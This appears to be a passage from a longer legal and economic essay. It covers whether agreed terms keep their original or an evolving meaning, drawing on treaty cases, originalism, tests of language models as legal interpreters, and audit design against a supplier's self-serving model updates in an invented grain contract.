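The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the usual rules for interpreting a treaty's words. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about the treaty, later practice that establishes their agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows supplementary means, such as drafting records, to confirm a reading or to help when Article 31 leaves the meaning unclear or absurd.

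Tribunals apply these articles even to treaties much older than 1969 because they regard the articles as stating customary law. But neither article specifies whether the "ordinary meaning" is that of the year of signing or the year of the dispute. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the drafts, proposed a provision on this in 1964, but the drafters dropped it. *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Waldock's remark that treaty interpretation is "to some extent an art, not an exact science".

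### How generic terms came to evolve

The International Court of Justice faced the choice of date in *Namibia (S.W. Africa)* (1971), after the Security Council asked it about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations, whose Covenant of 1919 described the well-being and development of peoples in mandated territories as a "sacred trust". The judges accepted that they had to follow the parties' intentions at the time of the Covenant. However, they held that concepts such as the "sacred trust" were "by definition evolutionary", so the parties must have accepted that the content of these concepts would develop. By 1971 the trust had come to include self-determination and independence.

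Seven years later the Court stated this as a presumption about generic terms, which are words for a whole class of things or activities. Greece had brought a case against Turkey over the seabed of the Aegean, relying on a 1928 treaty for the peaceful settlement of disputes. When it joined that treaty, Greece had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". It now argued that this exclusion couldn't cover the continental shelf, a legal concept unknown when it joined. The Court presumed that Greece had meant a generic term to follow the law as it developed, a presumption it found especially strong because the treaty was general and of continuing duration. The exclusion therefore covered the dispute, and Greece lost its case.

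The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization used the same idea in *US–Shrimp* (1998). The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their fleets to protect sea turtles, and it relied on an exception in a 1947 trade agreement for measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". Some of the complaining countries argued that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals. The Appellate Body read it in light of current environmental concerns, noted that the states founding the organization in 1994 had endorsed sustainable development, and concluded that the phrase covered the turtles. (The United States still lost, because it had applied the ban unfairly.) The Appellate Body also relied on modern biology, which shows that living species can run out, and this weakens the case as evidence for evolving meaning. Turtles could presumably run out in 1947 too.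 On that view, people had learned more about what was exhaustible without the phrase changing its meaning, just as the grain parties might learn that some clean-looking batches had contained fumonisin all along.

In *Iron Rhine* (2005), an arbitral tribunal extended evolving interpretation beyond generic terms. An 1839 treaty gave Belgium a right of passage by rail across Dutch territory towards Germany, and Belgium wanted to reopen and modernise the line. The tribunal said the dispute concerned new technology and not the meaning of a generic term, but it still preferred an evolving interpretation because this would keep the treaty effective for its purpose. A right limited to 19th-century trains would have been of little use to Belgium.

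### "Comercio" on the San Juan River

The International Court of Justice stated the doctrine most fully in *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). An 1858 treaty made Nicaragua sovereign over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica, which owns part of one bank, a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rican boats later began carrying tourists, and the two countries disagreed about whether the right covered this use.

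The judges first had to translate "con objetos". Nicaragua read it as "with articles" of trade, and Costa Rica as "for the purposes" of trade. The judges chose "purposes", mainly because the rest of the sentence, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", made no sense after "articles". They also noted that the 1858 treaty replaced a peace treaty that the two countries had signed in 1857 but never ratified, which used "artículos de comercio", an unambiguous phrase for goods. In 1887 both countries had translated the disputed phrase into English as "for the purposes of commerce".

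The remaining question was what "comercio" meant. Costa Rica cited 19th-century dictionaries that gave the word a second meaning, dealings between people in general. The judges rejected this meaning because it would cover almost all navigation, leaving no reason to mention commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods and excluded services. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit, but denied that anyone then called this commerce.

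The judges answered Nicaragua in the following steps:

1. An interpreter looks for the parties' common intention, which by definition dates from when they made the treaty.
2. That intention may have been to give a term a meaning capable of evolving. Applying today's meaning then carries out the original intention.
3. If the parties used a generic term, they must have known that its meaning was likely to change.
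4. If they also made the treaty for a very long period or without an end date, the Court presumes, as a general rule, that they intended the meaning to evolve.
5. "Comercio" is generic because it refers to a class of activity, and the 1858 treaty has unlimited duration. It was meant to settle a border permanently, and it calls the right of navigation "perpetual".
6. The present meaning of "comercio" therefore governs.

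Carrying passengers can now count as commerce, so Costa Rica's right covers boats whose passengers, including tourists, pay more than a token price. It doesn't cover police boats or public services that don't aim to make money. Villagers who use the river to reach a school or a doctor without paying also fall outside "comercio", but the judges inferred a separate right for them from the treaty as a whole, reasoning that its drafters can't have meant to cut riverside villages off from everyday travel. Other parts of an agreement can thus provide much of what a party might seek from an evolving term.

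Lawyers had associated evolving interpretation mainly with human rights treaties. The case note *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) describes the judgment as significant because it applied this method so clearly in general international law.

### Terms that kept their original meaning

In the same judgment, the Court acknowledged that it had kept to the original meaning in other cases. One, from 1952, concerned an 1836 treaty that let American consuls in Morocco decide "disputes" between Americans. Modern lawyers might take the word to mean only civil disputes, but the Court found that people in Morocco at the time also used it for criminal cases. Because an original meaning can be wider than the modern one, keeping to it may not limit a party's duties as the party expects.

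Another case, from 1999, concerned an island in the Chobe River between Botswana and Namibia. An 1890 treaty had put the border in the "centre of the main channel", and the Court asked what those words meant in 1890. But it was willing to use present-day science to work out which channel fitted the description. This is a helpful precedent for model updates because it separates the meaning of a rule from the methods used to apply it. Under a fixed meaning of "contaminated", the supplier could still use a more accurate model to find the batches that the original rule covers.

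The Eritrea–Ethiopia Boundary Commission (2002) interpreted three treaties, from 1900, 1902 and 1908, that defined a border by naming rivers and other landmarks. It accepted the doctrine of "contemporaneity", under which names and expressions keep the meaning they had when the parties made the treaty. If later meanings applied, territory could change hands because mapmakers had moved a name, as Marco Polo did by mistake with "Madagascar".

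### What the parties do afterwards

The parties to a treaty can also change its meaning by later agreement. In the San Juan case, the judges distinguished this from the use of a term that was meant to evolve. Through later practice, parties can tacitly agree to depart from their original intention, whereas giving an evolving term its current meaning carries that intention out. Judge Skotnikov, writing separately, would have relied on practice in that case, because Costa Rican operators had been carrying tourists on the river for years before the dispute reached the Court.

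The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted 13 conclusions about such agreements and practice. Several of them bear directly on agreed terms:

- Parties agree on an interpretation only if they share an understanding of it that they know about and accept.
- Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction.
- The weight of later practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it.
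- Practice can help show whether the parties are presumed to have intended a term to evolve.

The first two conclusions make it hard for a silent update to change an agreed term. If the buyer doesn't know that the supplier's model has changed, its acceptance of deliveries isn't evidence of what it thinks "contaminated" means. If the supplier has announced the new threshold and the buyer keeps accepting and paying for grain on that basis, the supplier has a much better case that the meaning has changed.

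The International Court of Justice (2026) applied a demanding version of this test. The International Labour Organization had asked whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, which its text never mentions. A large majority of the states bound by the convention had accepted that it does, but a few had objected. The Court held that the objections ruled out any agreement based on practice. It also held that the organization's supervisory bodies could not establish such an agreement by their own statements, although they had said for decades that the convention protects the right. This suggests that a long series of consistent verdicts from a monitoring model would not show that the grain buyer and supplier agree with it.

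The Court nevertheless found, by 10 votes to 4, that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned that the convention lets workers' organizations arrange their "activities", a broad word whose ordinary meaning includes strikes. It didn't need to claim that the word's meaning had changed since 1948. A broad term can cover things the parties never listed, so a judge should check whether the term is broad enough before asking whether its meaning has evolved.

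The Court also drew support from two human rights treaties from 1966. One explicitly protects the right to strike, and only four of the states bound by the labour convention have joined neither. After considering those four individually, the Court concluded that the treaties helped establish a common understanding. This is hard to reconcile with its finding on practice, since some of the same states had openly objected. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, dissenting judge Peter Tomka argued that the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Xue Hanqin, who also dissented, called the result human rights advocacy. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but argues that the Court needed reasoning better grounded in the consent of states. The opinion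 isn't binding, though it may influence labour law in the 158 countries that have ratified the convention.

### Does "presumed intention" hide a judge's choice?

Critics suspect that the parties' presumed intention is often a judge's own preference. Soon after the San Juan judgment, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic questioned its presumption in a blog post. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) discusses the post. In his summary, the Court needed only a generic term and a perpetual regime to keep updating the meaning of "commerce". The judgment contains no evidence that anyone in 1858 considered whether the word's meaning would change.

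The two conditions also fail to separate the cases where meaning evolved from those where it stayed fixed. "Dispute" refers to a class of things as much as "commerce" does, yet it kept its original meaning in the Morocco case. The 1858 treaty drew a permanent border, and the judges treated its permanence as a reason to let the meaning of "comercio" evolve. The treaties between Ethiopia and Eritrea's former colonial ruler also drew permanent borders, but there the Commission fixed the meaning of the words. One can reconcile these results by saying that a landmark identifies a place while "comercio" describes an activity, but that explanation relies mostly on the type of term and little on duration.

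One reply is that a fixed meaning also depends on a presumption. The negotiators of 1858 probably didn't intend to limit their words to the meanings of their own decade either, and a court has to apply some meaning. The choice of words can also be evidence of intent. A state that replaces "articles of commerce" with a broader phrase and calls the right "perpetual" gives a judge some reason to think it wanted the right to last in a changing economy. This reply is fairly persuasive for the San Juan treaty, but it would be weaker for a contract whose drafters had copied the term from a template.

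Another reply is that evolving meaning can result from ordinary interpretation and doesn't require a separate method. During the International Law Commission's debate in 2018, one member objected that a draft conclusion presented an abstract choice between original and evolving meaning, which the Commission had decided to avoid. The member proposed wording limited to whether later conduct helps show that a term can evolve. The final text uses later conduct in the same way but keeps the words "presumed intention". A judge can check the presumption against that conduct, although conduct from a century after signing is weak evidence of what the negotiators wanted.

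Recent scholarship suggests that some discretion will remain whatever the wording. Peat, reviewing 75 years of the Court's practice, finds its approach to interpretation flexible and dependent on context. A Verfassungsblog article on the Court's 2025 climate opinion argues that interpreters who begin from the consent of states emphasise different parts of the Vienna rules from those who begin from the coherence of the law as a whole. The critics are probably right that the doctrine predicts decisions poorly. It is more useful as a list of things to investigate, and parties that want certainty have to state the date of meaning themselves.

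### Applying the doctrine to "contaminated"

A judge who borrowed the treaty approach for the grain agreement would have six questions to ask:

1. Does the agreement define the term or specify a date for its meaning?
2. Does the term describe a class whose contents could change, or does it identify a particular place, object or quantity?
3. How long did the parties expect the agreement to last?
4. Would the old meaning defeat the agreement's purpose?
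5. Have both parties knowingly accepted a new meaning, in words or by their conduct?
6. Who uses the term in the new way?

After a model update, the most important question is whose usage determines a term's meaning. In the Aegean case, the meaning followed general international law, and in *US–Shrimp* the Appellate Body looked to the concerns of the community of nations. In the San Juan River case, the judges rejected both countries' readings and asked what counts as commercial today. None of these tribunals let a term's meaning change because one party's private usage had changed. Nicaragua couldn't have narrowed Costa Rica's right by adopting its own definition of "comercio". Similarly, a grain supplier can't narrow its duty by installing a model with a higher threshold, even if it acts in good faith.

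The table applies the questions to some invented variations on the agreement. Except in the last row, the contract doesn't define "contaminated".

| What happens | Meaning that probably governs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and the grain trade start counting a newly identified toxin, and the contract has no end date | New | Generic term, long duration, common usage |
| The same change happens, but the contract covers one harvest | Old | The parties had little reason to expect change |
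| The supplier's new model raises its threshold from 8 units to 10, without notice | Old | Private usage |
| The supplier announces the threshold of 10, and the buyer accepts it in practice for two years | New | Both parties knew and accepted |
| One developer updates both parties' models, and neither party notices | Old | No shared understanding that the parties knew about |
| The contract defines "contaminated" as more than 8 units of fumonisin, and a better test becomes available | Old limit, new test | The number is fixed, but the skill of measuring can improve |

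If the original 60 batches matched common usage at signing and that usage hasn't changed, the 20 that the supplier's update released are still contaminated under the contract. The parties could avoid this result by agreeing that "contaminated" means whatever the supplier's current model labels contaminated. This would be a special meaning under Article 31, and the buyer would bear the risk of every update.

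Common usage is harder to distinguish from private usage if most of the grain trade relies on one developer's model. A single update could then change, within a week, how hundreds of firms sort their grain. The treaty cases offer little guidance because concepts such as the continental shelf developed over years through the open acts of many states. A judge would have to find out whether people in the trade had knowingly adopted the new category or had just not noticed that their software had changed.

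## Choosing the date of meaning in statutes and constitutions

Judges who read old statutes and constitutions also have to choose between fixed and evolving meaning. They often have less evidence of intent than a treaty tribunal, because a large assembly wrote the text and its members may have wanted different things. The text also binds people who had no part in writing it. The debate has produced a distinction between changing a word's meaning and applying the same meaning to new facts, which is useful for agreed terms.

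### The case for fixed meaning

According to Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, nearly all originalists share two ideas about constitutional meaning. The fixation thesis is a claim about how communication works: the language and context of the time when a text was drafted and ratified determine what it communicates. The constraint principle is that judges and officials ought to keep to that original meaning.

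Solum supports the first with the word "deer", which in a twelfth-century letter could mean any kind of animal. A reader who took it to mean only deer in the modern sense would make a factual mistake. Similarly, the United States Constitution guarantees the states protection against "domestic violence", which now usually means abuse within a household but in the 1780s meant unrest within a state.

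Early originalists looked for the framers' intentions. Critics replied that nobody could establish the intentions of a whole convention, let alone those of the state conventions that ratified its work. In 1986 Antonin Scalia urged originalists to look for original meaning instead of intent. Most now look for original public meaning, roughly what a competent reader of the time would have understood from the text.

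The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to a statute in *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019). Dominic Oliveira drove for a trucking company under a contract that called him an independent contractor and sent disputes to arbitration. A 1925 Act requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses, but it exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. Today that phrase suggests an employer and an employee, which would leave Oliveira outside the exemption. But in 1925, dictionaries defined "employment" more or less as a synonym for "work", so the Court unanimously held that the exemption covered him.

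The Court gave two reasons for using the 1925 meaning. If judges could give old words new meanings, they would in effect amend statutes without the legislature. They might also upset the plans of people who had relied on the old rule.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people who consult a statute today mostly read it in today's English. A trucking company that looked up the exemption might well have thought it covered only employees. The first reason doesn't depend on what anyone expected, so it is the better argument for fixed meaning.

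Another objection is that the original meaning may settle very little. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that "two Senators" means two, but argues that where the founding generation disagreed about a provision, there was no single correct meaning for a judge to discover. Solum allows for some of this with "construction zones", where the original meaning is too vague to decide a case and judges have to rely on other considerations. McGinnis and Rappaport think the interpretive methods of the period can fill such gaps, and they dispute Solum's account of the history in *What Is Original Public Meaning?* (2024).

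### The case for evolving meaning

The American legal scholar William Eskridge made the best-known argument for evolving meaning in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1994). A statute can stay in force for a century while society and the laws around it change, mostly in ways the original legislators could not foresee, and later legislatures rarely have time to revise it. A judge who follows the original legislators' expectations may therefore defeat their purpose. Eskridge gives present circumstances the most weight when the text is unclear and the original expectations are out of date.

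Critics usually reply that a judge who updates a statute also decides which social changes justify the update. A legislature that leaves an old rule alone may have been too busy to revise it, but it may also prefer the rule as it is.

Canadian courts describe their constitution as a "living tree", a phrase from a 1929 case about whether women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. Canada's Supreme Court had ruled that they were not, based on how people understood the law in 1867. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed that decision. Lord Sankey wrote that the constitution was a living tree capable of growth "within its natural limits". The best argument for this approach is that a constitution is hard to amend and has to serve later generations. Critics answer that its drafters made it hard to amend on purpose, and that nobody has said where the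 natural limits are. The case is also weaker evidence for evolving meaning than its fame suggests, because "persons" could include women in 1867 too. The main change since then was in the assumption that women could not hold public office.

Solum suggests that many opponents of originalism may accept the fixation thesis and reject only the constraint principle. They would then agree with originalists about what the words meant but disagree about how far judges should follow that meaning. *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020) attacks the fixation thesis itself. It opens with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's remark that law becomes concrete only in all its applications, which casts doubt on any sharp line between what a law means and how judges apply it.

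### New meanings and new applications

British courts say that a statute is "always speaking". The barrister George Coode used the phrase in 1845 to explain why drafters should write laws in the present tense. It now means instead that judges should usually take account of changes since the legislature passed an Act. For example, a 1990 Act regulating human embryos defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later found a way to create embryos without fertilisation. The House of Lords held that the Act covered these too, reading the definition as describing when an embryo starts to count, not how it has to be made.

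In *Applying Laws Across Time*, Kelly (2024) finds at least four different principles behind the phrase. In an earlier thesis, *Loquacious legislature*, Kelly argues that courts should treat legislation as if the legislature were constantly re-enacting it. Taken literally, that would produce odd results. For example, an Act of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men", when "sad" meant sober and discreet.

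Lord Leggatt used this example in a 2023 tax judgment, published by The National Archives. He argued that the rule is too general to be meaningful and that different kinds of change call for different treatment. The last column of the table adds an invented example from a grain agreement for each kind.

| What changes | Lord Leggatt's approach | Example from a statute | Grain example |
|---|---|---|---|
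| Ordinary usage | Keep the old meaning | "Sad men" | "Sound" comes to mean "sustainably grown" |
| Social values | Apply present values | What counts as "cruel" | Standards for "humane" pest control become stricter |
| Scientific knowledge | Apply present knowledge | "Bodily harm" includes psychiatric illness | Chemists find that a familiar mould toxin is harmful |
| Technology | No presumption either way | Whether a bicycle is a "carriage" | Driverless vehicles deliver grain that must travel "by truck" |

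A word's meaning changes only in the first row. In the other rows, the meaning stays the same, but the set of things the word applies to may change. Yu's *The 'Always Speaking' Principle of Statutory Interpretation* explains the principle in terms of intension (the meaning) and extension (the things the word applies to). A "frozen" concept keeps both, while the extension of a "live" concept can change over time.

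Two cases about bicycles show why a new invention needs no special rule. In 1879 an English court held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against furious driving. A year later another court held that it was not a "carriage" under a law that charged road tolls. Bicycles were equally new in both cases, but the first law protected the public, while the second imposed a charge, and courts read laws that impose charges more narrowly.

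American judges who favour fixed meaning make a similar distinction. A 1937 Act taxes the "money remuneration" of railroad employees, and some railroads later began paying them partly in stock options. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States*, Gorsuch (2018) held for a five-to-four majority that the options were not taxable, because in 1937 "money" meant a medium of exchange and people don't usually buy things with stock. He added that pay by electronic transfer would count as money even if it was uncommon in 1937, since what serves as a medium of exchange can change. Breyer (2018), dissenting, thought the phrase ambiguous. A fixed meaning therefore allows new applications, but judges can still disagree about what that meaning was.

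### When is a newspaper a newspaper?

The 2023 case shows how hard it can be to separate meaning from application. Britain charged no value added tax on "newspapers", and European law barred it from extending the exemption beyond its scope at the end of 1975. The publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun* claimed the exemption for its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. Hamblen and Burrows (2023) explain in *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v News Corporation UK & Ireland Ltd* that a tribunal had found that the digital and printed editions had essentially the same content. It had also found that the exemption was meant to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, which digital editions also do.

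The publisher still lost. Hamblen and Burrows, writing for four of the five judges, asked what people in 1975 would have regarded as the defining features of a newspaper. They identified two: it was a printed object, and a buyer could read it without a separate device. Colour photographs or a substitute for paper would have been a difference of degree, but a digital edition differed in kind. The requirement to give tax exemptions a strict reading supported this conclusion.

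Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought that asking what people in 1975 would have called a newspaper was the wrong question. Every newspaper they knew was printed, so they could only have been referring to printed ones, but that doesn't make printing part of the word's meaning. If someone in 1972 had imagined a digital edition, they could have called it a new form of newspaper. He decided the case on the purpose of the tax law and the need to read exemptions strictly.

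His point applies to test batches. Suppose every batch that the grain parties tested at signing was wheat, and the supplier later sells maize. The parties had no maize to test at signing, so the fact that nobody called it "contaminated" then is no evidence that the term excludes it.

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) raised a similar problem about what an original meaning includes. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss someone "because of" that person's sex, and the Court had to decide whether this protects gay and transgender employees. Gorsuch, writing for six justices, accepted for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 referred only to the biological difference between men and women. But he reasoned that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, and would keep a woman attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex. The Act therefore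 covered the case, even if nobody in 1964 expected it to.

The three dissenters also claimed to follow the original meaning. Samuel Alito argued that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the Act this way. Brett Kavanaugh argued that the majority had combined the literal meanings of separate words and missed the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Both sides read the Act as of 1964, so agreeing on a date did not settle the dispute. They disagreed about whether people's expectations of how a rule would apply are evidence of its meaning, and how strong that evidence is.

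### Proving what a word used to mean

Judges usually start with dictionaries from the right period. In *New Prime*, the Court also looked at legal writing from the time and at the neighbouring word "workers", which easily covers independent contractors. This was sensible because a dictionary lists the senses a word can have but doesn't show which one a particular text used.

Some judges also search a corpus, a large collection of texts from the period, and read a sample of the passages in which the word appears. This can show which meaning was most common, but that meaning isn't necessarily the only ordinary one. It also can't settle whether a word covers things that didn't exist yet. In a corpus from 1975, "newspaper" would refer only to printed newspapers, which is consistent with both readings in the News Corporation case. Statistical measures of word change have the same limitation.

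Surveys give more direct evidence of how people apply a word. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary people would probably be the most useful method. But researchers can survey only living speakers, so they can't use this method to find out how people applied a word in 1925.

### Asking a language model

A few American judges and scholars have proposed consulting a language model instead. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested it in a concurring opinion in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that these models are trained on so much text of every kind that they can predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he described the models more cautiously, as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

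Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the idea on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged. They asked 15 models, in nine wordings, whether the policy covered each loss. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed that the loss was not covered.

The models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the wordings are confusing even for people, but leaving out the four that caused the most trouble raised the share of consistent verdicts only to 33%. GPT-4 did better than most, giving the same verdict under all nine wordings on 5 of the 138 disputes and under eight on another 63.

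A bias towards "yes" probably explains some of the inconsistency. A model that always answered "yes", or chose the first option, would find the loss covered under five of the wordings and not covered under the other four. One small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the disputes, so its answers may have depended little on the facts.

The results also varied with the version of the model. The table shows how many of the 138 losses each of four models judged to be covered under the simplest wording, before and after instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow instructions). By comparison, a majority of people thought that 84 were covered.

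| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 127 | 53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

None of this tuning was meant to change what "accessory" or "landscaping" means, but a judge who asked Gemma before and after it would have received opposite answers in many cases.

GPT-4 came closest to human judgment. With the best wording, and a cut-off that Purushothama and colleagues chose using the human answers, its probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. Some of the errors may reflect noise in the human data, because each dispute had only about 30 human judgments, which gives a near-even split a margin of error of about 18 points. Noise wouldn't explain the worst errors, though. In one case a bathtub full of paint leaked, and GPT-4 strongly favoured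 coverage for "escape of water" although only 17% of people did.

These models are old or small by 2026 standards, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Current models may do better, although Huang found that some recent ones still favour a particular word or position. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Choi that generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found considerable variation. A lawyer could try many wordings and show the court only the one that gave a favourable answer.

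Even a model that answered consistently would probably read "contracts of employment" in its modern sense unless the question specified a date. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model may repeat what people say about a word, for example in online discussions, instead of summarising how they use it.

In the grain dispute, the supplier's own model changed its reading of "contaminated". If a judge asked a model from the same developer what the word ordinarily means, the answer could repeat the supplier's new reading. The judge would at least need to record the model version and the exact wording of the question, try several versions and wordings, and give the parties a chance to respond.

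### From a statute to an agreement between two parties

Public meaning matters for a statute because the people it binds can't know what each legislator had in mind. But if the grain buyer and supplier both used "contaminated" in an unusual sense when they signed their contract, American law would generally enforce that shared sense, even if it differs from the dictionary definition. So evidence of intention, which originalists largely gave up on for constitutions, is much more useful for contracts. The parties may also have the original test batches with each side's verdicts, which are better evidence of what they meant than any dictionary or corpus.

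The argument from democratic authority doesn't carry over directly to contracts, but consent supports fixed meaning at least as strongly. Each party accepted the duty as they understood it at signing, and perhaps set the price accordingly. The main argument for evolving meaning is weaker, because two companies can amend a contract far more easily than a country can amend its constitution. If one company refuses to amend, a judge who updates the term anyway may take away something that company paid for.

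Lord Leggatt's distinctions apply fairly well here, and for the grain update they lead to the same results as the treaty cases. A more accurate test for the same toxin is like an advance in science. A higher threshold is closer to a change in usage, but the case for applying the new meaning is weaker than with "sad", because only one party's usage has changed. Present values would determine the meaning of a term such as "humane" pest control, at least in a long contract.

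Statutes can still affect the contract indirectly. A food-safety law may protect the people who eat the flour, who had no part in the negotiation, whatever the parties agreed. If the parties took the word "contaminated" from such a law, a judge has good reason to use the law's meaning. The judge must then decide whether the parties meant the law as it stood when they signed or as the legislature and courts might later change it.

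## Telling honest change from opportunistic reinterpretation

Whichever date a judge uses to fix a term's meaning, a party that profits from a new reading has a reason to argue for it. Opportunistic reinterpretation means adopting or keeping a changed reading of an agreed term because it is profitable. A grain supplier might choose a model update because it reduces quarantines, or install the update for another reason, notice the savings and say nothing. The second case is probably more common, and it leaves less evidence because the supplier doesn't have to plan anything.

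### Why control over retraining is worth money

Suppose each quarantined batch in the invented grain agreement costs the supplier $500 in storage and lost sales. Releasing the 20 dropped batches then saves the supplier $10,000. The buyer bears the harm and can't stop the supplier from retraining its own model.

Economists call this kind of agreement an incomplete contract because it doesn't cover every situation. Oliver Williamson attributed these gaps to limited human foresight and warned that some people exploit them, which he called opportunism. Oliver Hart and John Moore emphasised that two parties can both observe something that neither can prove in court. The buyer may see quarantines fall and learn that the supplier has retrained its model, yet be unable to prove why. In Hart and Moore's theory, the owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract doesn't specify. Unless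 the agreement covers retraining, the supplier therefore decides when to retrain, what data to use, and which version to install.

The buyer can leave, but leaving may be expensive. In what economists call hold-up, one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it, and the other then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian analysed this problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). Suppose the buyer has built a mill beside the supplier's silos. The mill earns $90,000 a year with this supplier's grain and would earn $50,000 with grain from the next-best source. The supplier can worsen the deal by up to $40,000 a year before the buyer does better by leaving. That $40,000 is the "appropriable quasi-rent", and the supplier can take part of it by reading "contaminated" more narrowly,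 without openly raising the price.

Klein and his co-authors considered mergers, long-term contracts and joint ownership as protection. The grain parties could similarly own the model together, so that neither could retrain it alone. Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) returned to the best-known example, General Motors and its car-body supplier, Fisher Body. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed that any hold-up had occurred there. The theory is still useful because it predicts that the temptation will be greatest when the savings are large and the other party can't easily leave.

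### Biased reading without intent

A supplier can also sincerely believe a reading that suits it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is fair or correct in one's own favour. The series began with Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*.

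Students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same case file. Each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both sides money. Plaintiffs guessed higher awards than defendants did, and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

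In one experiment, some students learned their role before they read the file and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the difference is good evidence that knowing their role changed how students read the file. In another experiment, students read about this bias and listed the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who bargained without this step.

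Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania schools. Teachers' unions and school boards each named districts they considered comparable, and the districts the unions named had higher average salaries. This is weaker evidence of sincere bias, because negotiators may have picked convenient districts on purpose.

The supplier's staff could make similar choices when they select training examples or label borderline batches. They could also introduce a bias by checking some updates more carefully than others. In a hypothetical case, each candidate update changes the number of quarantined batches by five, with an even chance of an increase or a decrease. Engineers accept every decrease, but they investigate increases because quarantining more batches costs money, and they find a reason to reject half of them. After 20 candidates, the count has fallen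 by 25 on average, from 60 to 35, even though nobody chose a model in order to release contaminated grain.

The experiments suggest some easy precautions. The people who label disputed batches shouldn't know which verdict saves their employer money, and whoever approves an update should first write down the strongest argument against it. However, the participants were students bargaining over small sums, so the impasse rates don't predict how often companies would fail to agree.

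### How large a penalty an audit needs

The buyer can remove the profit from a changed reading without proving a motive. Let G be the amount the supplier saves, p the probability that an audit finds at least one released batch, and F the penalty if it does. Releasing the batches doesn't pay if pF is at least G, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

F = G/p

An auditor who picks 5 batches at random from all 1,000 will include at least one of the 20 dropped batches with probability 1 − C(980, 5)/C(1000, 5), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is about 10%, so the penalty has to be about $104,000. If the auditor picks 5 from the 60 batches that the term originally covered, the probability is 1 − C(40, 5)/C(60, 5), or about 88%, and a penalty of about $11,400 is enough.

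| Audit | Chance of finding a dropped batch | Single penalty needed | Penalty needed per batch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of all 1,000 | 10% | $104,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 of the 60 originally covered | 88% | $11,400 | $6,000 |
| 100 of all 1,000 | 88% | $11,400 | $5,000 |

A random audit therefore needs about 20 times as many laboratory tests to catch the supplier as often as the targeted one.

A single penalty has a loophole. The targeted audit would certainly catch the supplier if it released all 60 covered batches, but the supplier would save $30,000 and pay only $11,400. Charging for each released batch that the auditor finds closes the loophole. The targeted audit picks any given batch one time in 12, so a charge of $6,000 per batch found cancels the $500 saving per batch on average, however many batches the supplier releases.

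These figures assume that the supplier cares only about average profit, can't predict which batches the auditor will pick, and can pay the penalty. They also assume one audit per 1,000 batches, stored samples to test, an auditor who makes no mistakes, and a list of the 60 covered batches that doesn't come from the supplier's new model. If the supplier also risked losing customers, a smaller penalty would be enough. Quarantining the five batches that the update added would cost $2,500 and reduce the net saving to $7,500. The calculation uses $10,000 because a dishonest supplier could release those five as well.

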